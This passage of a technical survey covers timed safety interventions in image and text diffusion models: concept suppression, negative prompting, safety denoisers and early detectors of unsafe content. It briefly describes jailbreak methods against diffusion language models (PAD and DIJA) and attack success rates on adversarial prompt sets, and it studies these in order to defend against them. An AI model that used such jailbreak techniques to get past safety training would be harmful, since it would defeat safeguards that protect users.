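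*VESFlow* (2026), a project page, describes a stronger variant that also pushes away from the velocity of unsafe images. This variant lowered the four-step rates to 6.3% on Ring-A-Bell and 6.8% on MMA-Diffusion. Raising the cap in the plain version had already reached the same 6.3%. All these tests cover only nudity and violence in FLUX-family models.

### What the first step of a distilled model decides

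Gandikota and Bau (2025) compared SDXL with distilled versions of it in *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*. They decoded the predicted clean image at each step and measured how far it was from the finished image. The distilled models established the structure within their first step, while SDXL needed about 30% of its steps to get equally close.

Counting in steps exaggerates the difference, since one step of four is a quarter of the run. The more important difference is that the distilled model's first prediction from pure noise already shows a composition, while SDXL's is a blur. A classifier applied to the predicted clean image should therefore have more information to use at the first step of a distilled model, which may be one reason such a strong early correction can work.

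They then ran the first step with SDXL and the other three with a distilled model, SDXL-DMD. They measured variety as the average visual distance between images from the same prompt, over five prompts. They didn't report variety for the version that skips the first step.

| Model | Steps | Variety | FID | Prompt match (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 50 | 0.337 | 12.7 | 31.8 |
| Distilled | 4 | 0.264 | 15.5 | 31.7 |
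| SDXL for the first step only | 4 | 0.350 | 10.8 | 32.1 |
| Distilled, first step skipped | 3 | – | 10.1 | 31.7 |

The distilled model's first step makes its images alike, since replacing that step alone restored all the lost variety. The replacement worked best with almost no guidance, which fits the earlier finding that strong early guidance pushes every image the same way. Skipping the step also helped, though it somewhat reduced image quality. The experiment shows that the first step limits the range of compositions, but it doesn't rule out later steps adding or removing an object.

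### Negative prompts inside attention

Negative prompting is the technique most impaired by having fewer steps. In an ordinary model, the two predictions that classifier-free guidance combines start as similar blurs and stay close. In a distilled model, they can be two different, nearly finished pictures, and subtracting one from the other leaves artefacts, which a single-step model has no later steps to correct.

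A model may also lack negative prompts because of guidance distillation, which *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) distinguishes from few-step distillation. A guidance-distilled model learns to imitate the guided prediction in one pass and takes the guidance weight as an input. FLUX.1-dev is guidance-distilled but runs for 50 steps by default, so it still has enough steps for timing windows.

Chen, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized Attention Guidance*, move the subtraction into the attention layers. Each layer computes one output $Z^+$ for the prompt and another $Z^-$ for the negative prompt from the same image features, and extrapolates:

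$$\tilde Z = Z^+ + \phi\,(Z^+ - Z^-)$$

If the size of $\tilde Z$ (the sum of its absolute values) at an image position exceeds $\tau$ times that of $Z^+$, the method shrinks it to that limit. It then mixes the result with the original $Z^+$, using weights $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$. For FLUX, $\phi = 4$, $\tau = 2.5$ and $\alpha = 0.25$. For example, if $Z^+$ is (2, 1) and $Z^-$ is (1, 3), extrapolation gives (6, −7). Its size is 13, which exceeds the limit of 2.5 × 3 = 7.5. Shrinking it to 7.5 gives (3.5, −4.0), and mixing gives (2.4, −0.3). The second number, where the negative prompt was strong, is now close to zero, while the first has changed little.

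This also shortens the delay that Ban and colleagues found, because the negative prompt can take effect at the next layer instead of the next step. That makes negative prompting possible even in a one-step model.

Chen and colleagues measured this mostly with the negative prompt "Low resolution, blurry". FID fell from 26.2 to 24.0 in a one-step model and from 25.5 to 24.5 in FLUX.1-schnell with four steps. In FLUX.1-schnell, applying the method in only the first step gave the same FID and ImageReward (1.10, up from 1.03) as applying it in all four. In PixArt-Σ with 25 steps, applying it in only the first quarter of the run gave less than half the full gain in ImageReward. But blurriness affects the whole picture, and their examples show fine details improving when the guidance lasts longer. These scores also measure quality and prompt match, so they don't show whether an unwanted object has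 gone.

*VSF* tests removal directly. Its method, Value Sign Flip, puts both prompts into a single attention calculation and reverses the sign of the negative prompt's values:

$$Z = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K^+, K^-]^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)[V^+, -\alpha V^-]$$

The keys keep their sign, so an image position still attends to the negative prompt when it resembles the unwanted object. If such a position puts 40% of its attention on the negative prompt, then with $\alpha = 1$ it receives 0.6 of the prompt's average value minus 0.4 of the negative prompt's. A position that puts 5% there receives almost only the prompt's value. The strength of the negative prompt's effect therefore adapts to each position, layer and step without a schedule. In models where text and image tokens share attention, the method also needs an unflipped copy of the negative prompt and a mask, so that the flipped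 values reach only the image.

The test used 200 prompts, with two images per prompt. Each prompt described an object without an essential part, such as a bicycle without wheels. A vision-language model judged the results. The few-step methods ran on a distilled version of Stable Diffusion 3.5.

| Method | Unwanted part absent | Prompt followed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No negative prompt | 19.5% | 99.0% | 0.968 |
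| Normalized Attention Guidance, default | 22.0% | 99.3% | 0.968 |
| Normalized Attention Guidance, strong | 32.0% | 97.5% | 0.901 |
| Value Sign Flip, quality setting | 42.0% | 98.0% | 0.986 |
| Value Sign Flip, strong setting | 54.5% | 87.0% | 0.952 |
| Classifier-free guidance, 28 steps | 30.0% | 100% | 0.956 |

With only a few steps, Value Sign Flip removed more unwanted content than ordinary guidance did with 28, so a few-step model need not be harder to control. In human labels of 20 images per method, it scored 55%, against 25% for the strong version of Normalized Attention Guidance. But Value Sign Flip's strong setting failed on almost half of these deliberately difficult requests, too often for a safeguard.

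### Which controls survive

The methods that work with few steps make a large change to the network's prediction or attention within a single pass. Edits to other activations can also work, and timing can still matter with only four steps. Mazur and colleagues could remove cats from FLUX.1-schnell's images by intervening in the first two steps, but not in the last two.

Weight changes don't depend on accumulation either, because they act in every pass. Gandikota and Bau trained small adapters on SDXL that raise or lower one attribute, then loaded them into four distilled models without retraining. The age adapter changed the CLIP score by 20% in SDXL and by 18% to 27% in the distilled models. Suppression may transfer less reliably. Choi and Yoon copied a nudity-removing weight change from FLUX.1-lite to the four-step model. The attack success rate there fell from 41.7% to 28.7% on MMA-Diffusion,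 but only from 70.9% to 67.1% on Ring-A-Bell.

An intervention that doesn't depend on the number of steps can still fail. SAFREE edits the prompt, so it should work equally well with any sampler, but it left the Ring-A-Bell rate of eight-step FLUX at 64.6%. Choi and Yoon attribute this to FLUX's text encoder, which spreads the meaning of an unsafe word across the whole sentence.

If a method can act at chosen steps, the right window is easier to find in a short run. A four-step sampler has only ten possible windows of consecutive steps, compared with 1,275 in a 50-step run, so a developer can test all ten. With a one-step sampler, the developer chooses only the layers and the strength.

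## Timing in models that denoise text

A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them with tokens (words or word fragments) over many steps. In the most common design, which MDLM, LLaDA and Dream share, each blank holds a mask token. At every step, the network reads the whole row and predicts how likely each token is to belong in each blank. The sampler fills some of the blanks according to these predictions, then runs the network again. MDLM chooses which blanks to fill at random, while LLaDA and Dream choose them by the network's confidence.

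The share of tokens still masked takes the place of the noise level. If $\alpha_t$ is the share of tokens left intact at time $t$, a step from $t$ to a slightly cleaner time $s$ fills each remaining blank with probability

$$\frac{\alpha_s-\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t}$$

Going from 50% filled to 60% filled therefore gives each remaining blank a 0.1 / 0.5 = 20% chance of being filled.

An image model can adjust every part of the picture until the last step, but the ordinary sampler for masked text never changes a token once it has filled it in, even if later words make it a poor choice. Guidance therefore has to reach a position before the sampler fills it. Some samplers turn tokens back into masks so that the network can predict them again. *The Tokens Strike Back* (Yusuf, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes another design, the uniform-state model, which starts from random tokens instead of masks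 and can change any token at any step.

### When topic and sentiment take shape

Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, studied timing in four models: MDLM and SEDD with 124 million parameters each, Dream with 7 billion and LLaDA with 8 billion. They trained sparse autoencoders on activations recorded at many masking rates. To find the features for an attribute, they compared activations on two sets of texts, such as sports and business news for topic, positive and negative film reviews for sentiment, or formal and informal writing for style.

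They then generated text with the models, recorded these features at every step, and kept the texts that a classifier confidently assigned to the attribute. They define commitment time as the point by which a given percentage of the total change in the features has happened. In MDLM, which ran for 1,024 steps, half of the change had happened by step 22 for topic (2% of the run) and by step 232 for sentiment (23%). If the sampler fills blanks at an even rate, only about 2% of the text exists at step 22. Only half of the change in topic features has happened by then, although the paper's summary describes topic as committing within the first 2% of the run. The first eighth of the run accounted for 71% of the growth in topic features.

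The order differed between models. In LLaDA, about 72% of the growth in sentiment features came in the first eighth of the run, compared with 27% to 35% for topic and style. In Dream, all the growth came in the last quarter. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Dream inherited this pattern from the model that supplied its starting weights.

These measurements show when an attribute becomes readable in the network, which may not be when it becomes fixed. Zhou and colleagues achieved almost complete control of Dream with a schedule based on its feature growth, which steers only in the last quarter of the run. The attributes must still have been changeable at that point, even though the sampler had probably filled in most of the text.

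### Steering in proportion to growth

To steer a model, they shift each of an attribute's 20 strongest features by a fixed amount $\delta_j$, multiplied by an overall strength and a weight for the current step. They divide the run into blocks and set each block's weight to its feature growth divided by that of the fastest-growing block. For topic in MDLM, the first block has 71% of the growth and gets a weight of 1, so a block with 5% gets 0.05 / 0.71 = 0.07. Steering is therefore strongest while the attribute is forming and stops only in blocks with no growth.

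The justification is nearly the same optimisation problem that Bandara and colleagues solved for suppressing concepts in images, except that the cost can vary between steps. Let $s_t$ be the effect of steering on the attribute at step $t$ per unit of strength, and let the cost to the text be $c_t$ times half the square of the strength. The best strength is then proportional to $s_t/c_t$. For the same total cost, the best schedule shifts the attribute further than constant steering by a factor of

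$$\rho = \sqrt{1+\mathrm{CV}^2}$$

where CV is the standard deviation of $s_t/c_t$ divided by its mean, with each step weighted by its cost. If the effects at three steps are 4, 2 and 1 and the costs are equal, $\rho$ is 1.13. An attribute that forms evenly gives $\rho = 1$, so scheduling has no advantage.

Varying the steering strength with bad timing can work less well than keeping it constant. In the three-step example, constant steering achieves 88% of the best possible shift, while strengths of 1, 2 and 4, the reverse of the ideal order, achieve 57%.

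Nobody can observe $s_t$ and $c_t$ directly, so Zhou and colleagues use feature growth in place of $s_t$ and assume that $c_t$ varies little. This gives values of $\rho$ between 1.2 and 2.2 across the 12 combinations of model and attribute. In MDLM, SEDD and LLaDA, the more concentrated an attribute's growth was, the more text quality it gained from scheduling, as predicted. The attributes didn't fully follow this order in Dream, where all three have similar profiles.

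The main tests steered sentiment, topic and style separately, in each of the three pairs, and all together, making seven tasks. The researchers measured control by classifiers' confidence that the text had the wanted attribute. They measured text quality by perplexity, which is how improbable a text is according to another language model (Qwen2-7B), and by a language model's fluency ratings from 1 to 5. The fluency ratings agreed with the human consensus 73% of the time. For LLaDA, the researchers relied on fluency because strong steering produced repetitive text with misleadingly good perplexity scores.

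Each method uses the strength that gave the most control without letting quality fall below a set limit. Each cell below gives the result for constant steering, then for the schedule.

| Model | Control, one attribute | Fluency, one attribute | Control, several | Fluency, several | Fluency, no steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 89.5% / 89.1% | 2.06 / 2.15 | 75.8% / 78.0% | 2.00 / 2.01 | 2.32 |
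| SEDD | 97.7% / 89.1% | 2.00 / 2.17 | 89.7% / 88.6% | 1.99 / 2.11 | 2.23 |
| LLaDA | 95.0% / 84.8% | 2.56 / 2.97 | 84.1% / 76.5% | 2.20 / 2.75 | 3.56 |
| Dream | 99.5% / 98.8% | 2.05 / 2.21 | 95.3% / 95.8% | 1.69 / 1.34 | 3.75 |

The schedule mainly improves the quality of the text rather than control over its attributes. In MDLM, it lowered perplexity from 86.3 to 59.7 when steering a single attribute, with almost no loss of control. In LLaDA, it improved fluency but reduced control by about 10 points. In Dream, steering several attributes at once badly damaged the text with either schedule, though steering the easiest attributes less strongly recovered 0.70 points of fluency.

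*Learn and Steer* (2026), the ICML version of the work, reports that in the best cases steering strength reached 93% with three attributes at once and exceeded the strongest baseline by 15 points. On average across the tasks with several attributes, the schedule improved control by at most 2.2 points compared with constant steering, and that largest gain was in MDLM.

At equal control, the schedule produced better text than constant steering in 82% of cases, but at equal text quality it gave more control in only 47%. The researchers also tried constant steering within a limited interval, modelled on the one Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used for images. At equal control, this produced better text than steering throughout in 67% of cases, so avoiding the wrong steps helps even without a finely graded schedule. The schedule still produced better text than the interval in 72% of cases at equal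 control.

### Safety guidance at the start of a text

The Safety-Aware Denoiser (SAD), which Yusuf, Jiang and Park introduced in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026), adapts the image method Safe Denoiser to text. It compares the partial text with 500 to 1,000 unsafe reference texts by counting matching tokens. In principle, a single mismatch rules a reference out. The model's own draft would soon differ from all of them, so SAD tolerates mismatches at a small cost. It then combines the references into a probability $p_{\text{unsafe}}$ for each token at each position and changes the model's prediction $p$ to

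$$p_{\text{new}} \propto p\left(\frac{p}{p_{\text{unsafe}}}\right)^{\beta}$$

Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 0.2, but the references give the first 0.5 and the second 0.02. With $\beta = 0.5$, the second token becomes five times as likely as the first. The strength $\beta$ is a constant times a measure of how closely the draft matches the references.

In the main tests, SAD applies this correction only during roughly the first quarter of the run. The researchers took the idea from image studies, including Safe Denoiser and Safety-Guided Flow, then tested several windows. Windows placed after the first quarter had little effect on safety or quality, and longer windows made the text worse without making it safer. The researchers suggest that early steps determine whether the text will become hazardous, while later steps mostly refine the wording. If the sampler fills blanks at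 a steady rate, guidance directly affects only about a quarter of the tokens. The rest can become safer only because the network uses those tokens as context.

SAD modestly reduced unsafe outputs. On prompts likely to elicit toxic text, a safety classifier judged 38.4% of MDLM's outputs unsafe without SAD and 32.6% with it. For LLaDA, the rate fell from 19.8% to 14.8%.

Guidance reduced MDLM's copying of its training texts more when it lasted until 75% of the way through the run than when it stopped halfway. The starting point made almost no difference. Kim and colleagues likewise found that their longest window reduced copying of training images the most. Copying depends on the exact wording, and the model is still choosing words late in the run, so if guidance stops early, the model writes much of the passage without it.

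Results on jailbreaks, prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training, were inconsistent. In the instruction-tuned version of LLaDA, SAD lowered the attack success rate of PAD, which plants fixed phrases among the blanks, from 45.6% to 29.6%. Against DIJA, which surrounds the blanks with harmful text, the rate fell only from 59.5% to 57.4%. These figures come from the settings that scored best on the test. When Yusuf and colleagues later tested SAD on prompts they had not used for tuning, PAD's success rate rose from 58.7% to 63.3%. The second test also used different prompts, references and numbers of steps, but it provides no evidence that the earlier improvement generalizes.

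SAD also cut the instruction-tuned LLaDA's refusal rate on ordinary harmful requests from 87.4% to 6.6%, while the share of harmful answers barely changed. Part of this drop may be a change of wording, because the test identified refusals by searching for stock phrases. In a later test of SAD's successor on unsafe prompts, a phrase search found refusals in 53.5% of LLaDA's answers, but a classifier applied to the whole answer found them in 97.5%.

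### Choosing positions as well as steps

The successor, SADDER (October 2026), applies SAD's correction only at positions that look risky. It compares the network's activations at each position with their averages for harmful and safe responses, and corrects the prediction where they are closer to the harmful average. In masked models it does this during the first half of the run. An optional warm-up corrects every blank during the first quarter, before the selective correction begins.

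The table gives the share of unsafe continuations, then the perplexity of continuations of harmless prompts. RealToxicityPrompts and BeaverTails are the two sets of test prompts. The method in the last row generates eight texts and keeps the one that a safety model scores highest, which takes eight times the computation.

| Method | LLaDA, RealToxicityPrompts | LLaDA, BeaverTails | Dream, RealToxicityPrompts | Dream, BeaverTails |
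|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6% / 17.5 | 38.6% / 17.5 | 46.8% / 15.5 | 38.7% / 15.5 |
| SAD | 32.4% / 30.0 | 27.1% / 47.1 | 33.4% / 23.3 | 22.7% / 23.0 |
| SADDER | 29.4% / 18.4 | 29.9% / 27.8 | 35.9% / 18.1 | 34.1% / 20.0 |
| SADDER with warm-up | 31.2% / 44.3 | 24.4% / 44.1 | 34.7% / 21.3 | 27.7% / 20.5 |
| Best of eight | 19.0% / 19.5 | 18.6% / 19.5 | 24.6% / 16.9 | 20.0% / 16.9 |

SADDER preserved harmless text better than SAD in all four tests but was safer in only one. The guided methods differed in both strength and timing on RealToxicityPrompts, but on BeaverTails all three used the same strength and stopped at the halfway point. On BeaverTails, correcting every blank in the first quarter of denoising, instead of only the risky ones, lowered the unsafe rate from 34.1% to 27.7% in Dream and from 29.9% to 24.4% in LLaDA, although the two LLaDA versions also read activations from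 different layers. Correcting every blank in the second quarter as well lowered Dream's rate to 22.7% but raised LLaDA's to 27.1%. Guidance after the first quarter can therefore matter, at least in Dream, although the original SAD tests found that it had little effect in MDLM and LLaDA.

Reopening filled positions for another prediction didn't reliably reduce unsafe output. When SADDER reopened every position that looked risky on LLaDA, its unsafe rate rose from 29.4% to 30.6% on RealToxicityPrompts and fell from 29.9% to 27.5% on BeaverTails, though other settings changed too.

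In two uniform-state models, Yusuf and colleagues applied guidance at every step, since no token is final until the end. SADDER lowered the unsafe rate from 68.5% to 45.9% in UDLM and from 51.3% to 43.6% in Duo. They didn't test a shorter window, so the results don't show that guiding every step is best. They also found that the share of positions flagged as risky generally rises during generation. In a masked model, unsafe content may therefore become easiest to detect when few blanks are left for correcting it.

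### How text differs from images

Attributes settle at different times in both text and images, but the reasons for the order differ. Gaussian noise hides an image's fine patterns before its broad ones, whereas random masking is equally likely to hide any word. Text therefore has no equivalent of the coarse and fine frequencies that help explain why an image's layout settles before its detail.

The theory of critical windows doesn't depend on frequencies. Random masking meets the conditions that Li and colleagues set for noising in *Blink of an eye*. So does deleting words from the end, which is the equivalent of adding noise for models that write one word at a time.

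For text, the order may depend on how many words reveal each attribute. Suppose one word in ten reveals the topic and one in a hundred reveals the sentiment. After the sampler has filled 20 random positions, the chance that at least one reveals the topic is 88%, compared with 18% for sentiment. That would produce the order seen in MDLM, topic before sentiment. LLaDA's order may differ partly because its prompts included "I think this is", which suggests an opinion will follow, while MDLM generated text without a prompt.

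A steering schedule should therefore be based on measurements of the model and kind of prompt it will be used with. A schedule copied from MDLM to Dream would steer topic most strongly in the first eighth of the run, before Dream's topic features begin to grow.

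## Checking that an intervention did what was intended

Anyone who relies on timed control needs to check the results, because a schedule that looks sensible can still steer at steps where it has little effect. Diffusion models make such checks practical because a monitor can inspect the partial result before generation ends, software can record what it changed at each noise level, and a researcher can repeat a run from the same starting noise without the intervention. The repeat is essential because the image might have been harmless without the safeguard.

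### Inspecting the partial image

Image classifiers built for finished pictures can fail on noisy ones. *FLOWGUARD* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested such a classifier at step 20 of 50, and it flagged every image from all nine models tested, whether harmful or harmless. In Stable Diffusion 1.5 with evenly spaced steps, the noise at that point is still about 2.3 times as strong as the image.

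Their own detector, FlowGuard, first turns the noisy latent $z$ into a small picture. The model's decoder takes too much time and memory to run at many steps, so FlowGuard uses a linear approximation,

$$\hat{x} = Wz + b$$

and chooses $W$ and $b$ so that the result is as close as possible to the decoder's. About 100 pairs of latents and images are enough to get a blurry but recognisable picture, 128 pixels a side. Each model needs its own linear decoder, but all of them share one detector, so adding a model requires no new safety labels.

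A linear decoder keeps image and noise in the same proportions, so decoding a noisy latent gives an equally noisy picture. FlowGuard therefore filters out the high frequencies, which carry fine detail and are the first that noise hides, and passes only the low ones to the detector. A filter that keeps a tenth of the frequencies removes about 90% of the noise's power but leaves the main shapes. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead trains a small network to score the latent of the predicted clean image without decoding it.

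FlowGuard is trained in four stages that move from late steps, where the picture is fairly clear, to earlier ones. The first stage uses steps 30 to 49, and the last uses steps 20 to 30. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe images that the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, rose from about 0.75 at the earliest steps tested to 0.95 at the end of the run. A version trained at fixed noise levels peaked at 0.78 around steps 20 to 25 and fell to 0.67 by step 49. That version apparently had little or no training on clear images, so the comparison doesn't show how much of FlowGuard's advantage comes from the order of training and how much from the wider range of steps.

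At step 20, accuracy ranged from 74% in SDXL to 91% in FLUX.1. The paper gives no false-alarm rate, but for some models its other figures imply one:

| Model | Used to train the detector | Accuracy | Unsafe images caught | Harmless images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Yes | 90.2% | 88.4% | 8.0% |
| PixArt | Yes | 87.2% | 93.5% | 20.5% |
| Qwen-Image | No | 82.9% | 87.1% | 27.5% |

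In SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5, neither of which contributed to the detector's training, FlowGuard missed about a third of the unsafe images.

Even the lowest of these false-alarm rates would cause trouble in ordinary use. If 1% of requests would produce an unsafe image, 10,000 requests at the rates for Stable Diffusion 3 would set off 88 correct alarms and 792 false ones. Nine out of ten stopped runs would have been harmless.

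### Detectors that act earlier

In *Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025), Yang, Shi and colleagues detect unsafe prompts by classifying the noise that Stable Diffusion 1.5 predicts at step 5 of 50. Their detector, IGD, was 91.0% accurate at that step, and at a threshold that catches 95% of the unsafe prompts, it flagged 26% of the harmless ones. The corresponding figures were 80.8% and 54% at step 15, and 90.3% and 21% at step 50.

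This pattern is odd for a detector meant to recognise a forming picture, because the picture only gets clearer. The training labels may explain this. Every prompt from a collection called I2P is labelled unsafe and every caption from COCO, a set of everyday photographs, is labelled safe, whatever the resulting image shows. But Liu, Zhang and Long (2025) found in *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* that only 32% of the images generated from I2P prompts were unsafe. IGD may therefore have learned to recognise the kind of prompt, which affects the predicted noise from the first step.

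Liu, Zhang and Long labelled the images with a vision-language model and some human checks. Their detector, Wukong, applies words for unsafe content to the features at one of the U-Net's last cross-attention layers. They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that it scores a random unsafe image higher than a random safe one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. In SDXL, AUC was above 0.7 at the first step and peaked within the first ten. At step 10, it was 0.95 on their own test prompts and 0.88 on I2P.

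A decision at step 10 took about 1.9 seconds, compared with more than 10 seconds for generating the image and then checking it. Decoding one SDXL image took 0.46 seconds. FlowGuard reports cutting decoding from 8.1 seconds to 0.2, but the 8.1 seconds probably covers many decodes, so the saving per check may be much smaller than it sounds.

CSTI, the newest of these detectors, uses the two passes that classifier-free guidance already makes, one with the prompt and one without. In *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) subtract one block's activations in the pass without the prompt from its activations in the pass with the prompt. For each channel, they record the mean of this difference over the image and its root mean square. Both are useful because a difference of +2 in half the image and −2 in the other half has a mean of 0 but a root mean square of 2. A linear classifier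 combines these numbers from steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50 and makes a single decision after step 15. Stopping there cut generation time by more than 60%.

They set the alarm threshold with 200 harmless prompts that played no part in training. If $n$ of those prompts score at least as high as the new one, CSTI stops the run when

$$\frac{1+n}{201} \le 0.075$$

which means when $n$ is at most 14. This keeps the average false-alarm rate at or below 7.5%, provided that the harmless prompts in real use resemble the 200. A service whose users mostly ask for figure drawings would need to collect its own.

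For the main comparison, Li, Wu and colleagues instead set each detector's threshold so that the detector flagged 5% of a separate set of harmless test prompts. The table shows the share of unsafe prompts each detector caught, averaged over nudity and violence.

| Model | IGD | Wukong | CSTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 90.8% | 84.2% | 94.9% |
| SDXL | 83.8% | 80.0% | 94.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 75.9% | 77.6% | 92.4% |
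| Z-Image | 79.8% | 76.2% | 95.8% |

Wukong was designed for U-Nets, so its results on the two transformers in the last rows depend on how well Li, Wu and colleagues adapted it. The test also counts an alarm as correct if the prompt comes from an unsafe collection, even if the image would have been harmless. That is reasonable for blocking requests, but it doesn't show that CSTI can predict the image. CSTI also needs a pass without the prompt, which many distilled models no longer make.

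### Acting early or waiting for evidence

A detector has more evidence later in sampling, but an intervention made then can change less. The network's activations help somewhat, because they reveal a rough layout at the first step, when the predicted clean image is still a blur. But if the sampler adds fresh noise at each step, some details depend on noise it hasn't drawn yet, so early activations can't reveal them. Small objects can also appear almost halfway through, so a single early check may miss them.

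How early the check has to come depends on what the alarm does. If it only stops the run, waiting adds little computation. For a service that stops 5% of its runs, checking at step 20 of 50 instead of step 10 adds about 1% to the total. If the alarm switches on a safeguard, a later check means the safeguard may start too late to work. In the window test by Bandara and colleagues, most of the reduction in nudity came from suppression during the first third of the run, and FlowGuard's check at step 20 comes after that.

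One solution is to restart. *Hallucination Early Detection in Diffusion Models* (2026) does this for a different problem, missing objects that the prompt requests. At one intermediate step, it uses cross-attention maps and the predicted clean image to predict whether the objects will appear, and restarts with different noise if they probably won't. A safety system could instead restart from the same noise with the safeguard on from the first step. After an alarm at step 20, this would add 40% to the computation for that image. *Concept Corrector* (2025) continues the same run but checks it twice, about 20% and 60% of the way through, and removes the unwanted concept if it finds it.

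### Testing for cause

Monitoring can show that an unwanted concept is absent, but it takes an experiment to show why. A sound test compares runs that differ only in the intervention and excludes the other likely explanations:

| Control | Explanation that it rules out |
|---|---|
| Same prompt and noise, with and without the intervention | The starting noise made the difference |
| Unrelated intervention of the same size at the same steps | Any disturbance would have removed the concept |
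| One window at a time | Other steps did the work |
| Equal total suppression | The schedule was stronger, not better timed |
| Harmless prompts | The method damages every image |
| Several models | The result depends on one model's peculiarities |
| A judge that played no part in tuning | The method only learned to satisfy one detector |

Whether a prompt produces an unsafe image often depends on the starting noise. Of the images that Liu, Zhang and Long generated from their own unsafe prompts, 54% were unsafe, but 90% of the prompts produced at least one unsafe image in ten tries, so many prompts gave both safe and unsafe images. If a researcher picks runs that produced unsafe images and repeats them with a safeguard and new noise, many will produce safe images by chance. Reusing the original noise prevents this. If the sampler also adds fresh noise at each step, the researcher has to reuse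 that noise too.

Even with the same starting noise, a strong intervention at the first steps can change the layout of the image and remove the target concept by accident. Applying an unrelated intervention of the same size shows how often that happens. If suppressing nudity removes nudity from 60% of images, and an equally large push away from "bicycle" removes nudity from 20%, only the 40-point difference is good evidence that the suppression works as intended.

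Testing one window at a time shows where an intervention is effective, and Bandara and colleagues did this for nudity. Their comparison at nearly equal total suppression is less conclusive, because the same correction can change the image much more at an early step than at a late one. A more careful test would also keep the total change in the partial image equal.

A safety test needs to include harmless prompts, because otherwise a broken model that produces only grey squares would get a perfect score. Everyday captions can reveal general damage, but few of them are close to the forbidden concept, so a test of a nudity safeguard should also include prompts for swimmers, medical drawings and classical statues.

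The test on other models should directly measure whether the concept is removed. Bandara and colleagues used SDXL to check the order in which concepts lose their energy, but tested removal only on Stable Diffusion 1.4. *Decoupled Safety Control* did repeat its safety test on Stable Diffusion 3, where adding its method to SAFREE lowered the attack success rate on Ring-A-Bell from 27.8% to 3.8%.

Its appendix also shows how much the results depend on the judge. Four automatic judges and human annotators rated the same images, which were generated from the MMA-Diffusion prompts. Each cell gives the share of images rated unsafe.

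| Judge | Safe Latent Diffusion + Safety-Guided Flow | Safe Latent Diffusion + Decoupled Safety Control | SAFREE + Safety-Guided Flow | SAFREE + Decoupled Safety Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 29.7% | 16.9% | 42.3% | 16.7% |
| Q16 | 31.2% | 18.1% | 43.7% | 17.4% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 43.1% | 12.8% | 51.4% | 7.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 40.2% | 12.1% | 48.7% | 6.9% |
| Humans | 44.1% | 15.3% | 47.9% | 13.1% |

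Decoupled Safety Control came out ahead with all five judges, but the sizes of the differences depend on the judge. With Safety-Guided Flow, the rate of unsafe images was 12.6 points lower with Safe Latent Diffusion than with SAFREE by NudeNet's count, but only 3.8 points lower according to human annotators.

Tests with fewer prompts give less precise rates. *Decoupled Safety Control* gives a 95% confidence interval of 14.5% to 19.0% for its rate of 16.7% on 1,000 prompts. On Ring-A-Bell's 79 prompts, the same rate would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Testing two methods on the same prompts also allows a direct estimate of the difference between them. On SAFREE, Decoupled Safety Control's rate was 25.6 points lower than Safety-Guided Flow's, with an interval of 22.4 to 28.8.

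### Why rates differ between papers

Results from different papers are much harder to compare. Bandara and colleagues and *Decoupled Safety Control* both report attack success rates for Stable Diffusion 1.4 without a safeguard and for some of the same safeguards. The ESD and RECE methods in the table edit the model's weights.

| Safeguard | MMA-Diffusion, Bandara and colleagues | MMA-Diffusion, *Decoupled Safety Control* | UnlearnDiff, Bandara and colleagues | UnlearnDiff, *Decoupled Safety Control* |
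|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1% | 96.2% | 50.7% | 80.9% |
| ESD | 24.8% | 62.8% | 26.1% | 42.2% |
| RECE | 25.0% | 65.1% | 9.2% | 28.4% |
| SAFREE | 29.9% | 60.1% | 14.8% | 35.3% |

Both papers use NudeNet with a cut-off of 0.6, but they may have used it differently. *Decoupled Safety Control* applies the cut-off to the probability of a single "nude" class. Bandara and colleagues don't say which version of NudeNet they used or which of its labels count. NudeNet can classify whole images or detect separate body parts, and a score of 0.6 need not mean the same thing in both cases. Such a difference is the most likely cause of the gap, though neither paper gives enough detail to confirm it.

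The sampling also differs. Bandara and colleagues used 30 steps of DDIM, while *Decoupled Safety Control* used 50 steps of a sampler that adds fresh noise. The UnlearnDiff prompts probably differ too, since *Decoupled Safety Control* used 116 and most of Bandara and colleagues' rates match whole numbers of images out of 142. Different prompts can't explain the gap on MMA-Diffusion, where both papers' rates fit 1,000 prompts.

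Dividing by the unprotected rate doesn't make the two papers' results comparable. On MMA-Diffusion, SAFREE removes 56% of the successful attacks by one paper's figures and 38% by the other's. It is also the weakest of the three safeguards in one paper and the strongest in the other. We therefore can't tell whether Bandara and colleagues' timed suppression, at 12.2%, is safer than SAFREE with Decoupled Safety Control, at 16.7%. That would require running both with the same prompts, sampler and judge.

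### Suppressed or erased

Even when a reliable test shows that a concept never appears in a model's images, the model may have lost the ability to generate it (removal) or may only avoid generating it in response to ordinary prompts (avoidance). *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) makes this distinction and tests seven methods that edit the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.4, on ten kinds of object and three artists' styles.

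With ordinary prompts, all seven erasure methods seemed to work, and a classifier found the erased concept in fewer than 5% of images. In other tests the concept reappeared, in as many as 71% of images for one method. Some methods did well in one test and badly in another, so no single test was enough to establish that a concept had been erased. More thorough erasure also did more damage to unrelated concepts. The classifier recognised these in 52% to 60% of images for the three methods that best resisted the test with the highest recovery rate, compared with 70% to 75% for the other four. The study didn't cover nudity or violence, which may be harder to separate from the other concepts a model has learned.

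Guidance and activation steering aren't designed to remove a concept from the model, so the concept is fully available to anyone who can run the model without the intervention. A successful test of a timed safeguard therefore supports a claim only about the complete system tested, including its sampler, schedule and settings, and not about the model itself.

### What to log

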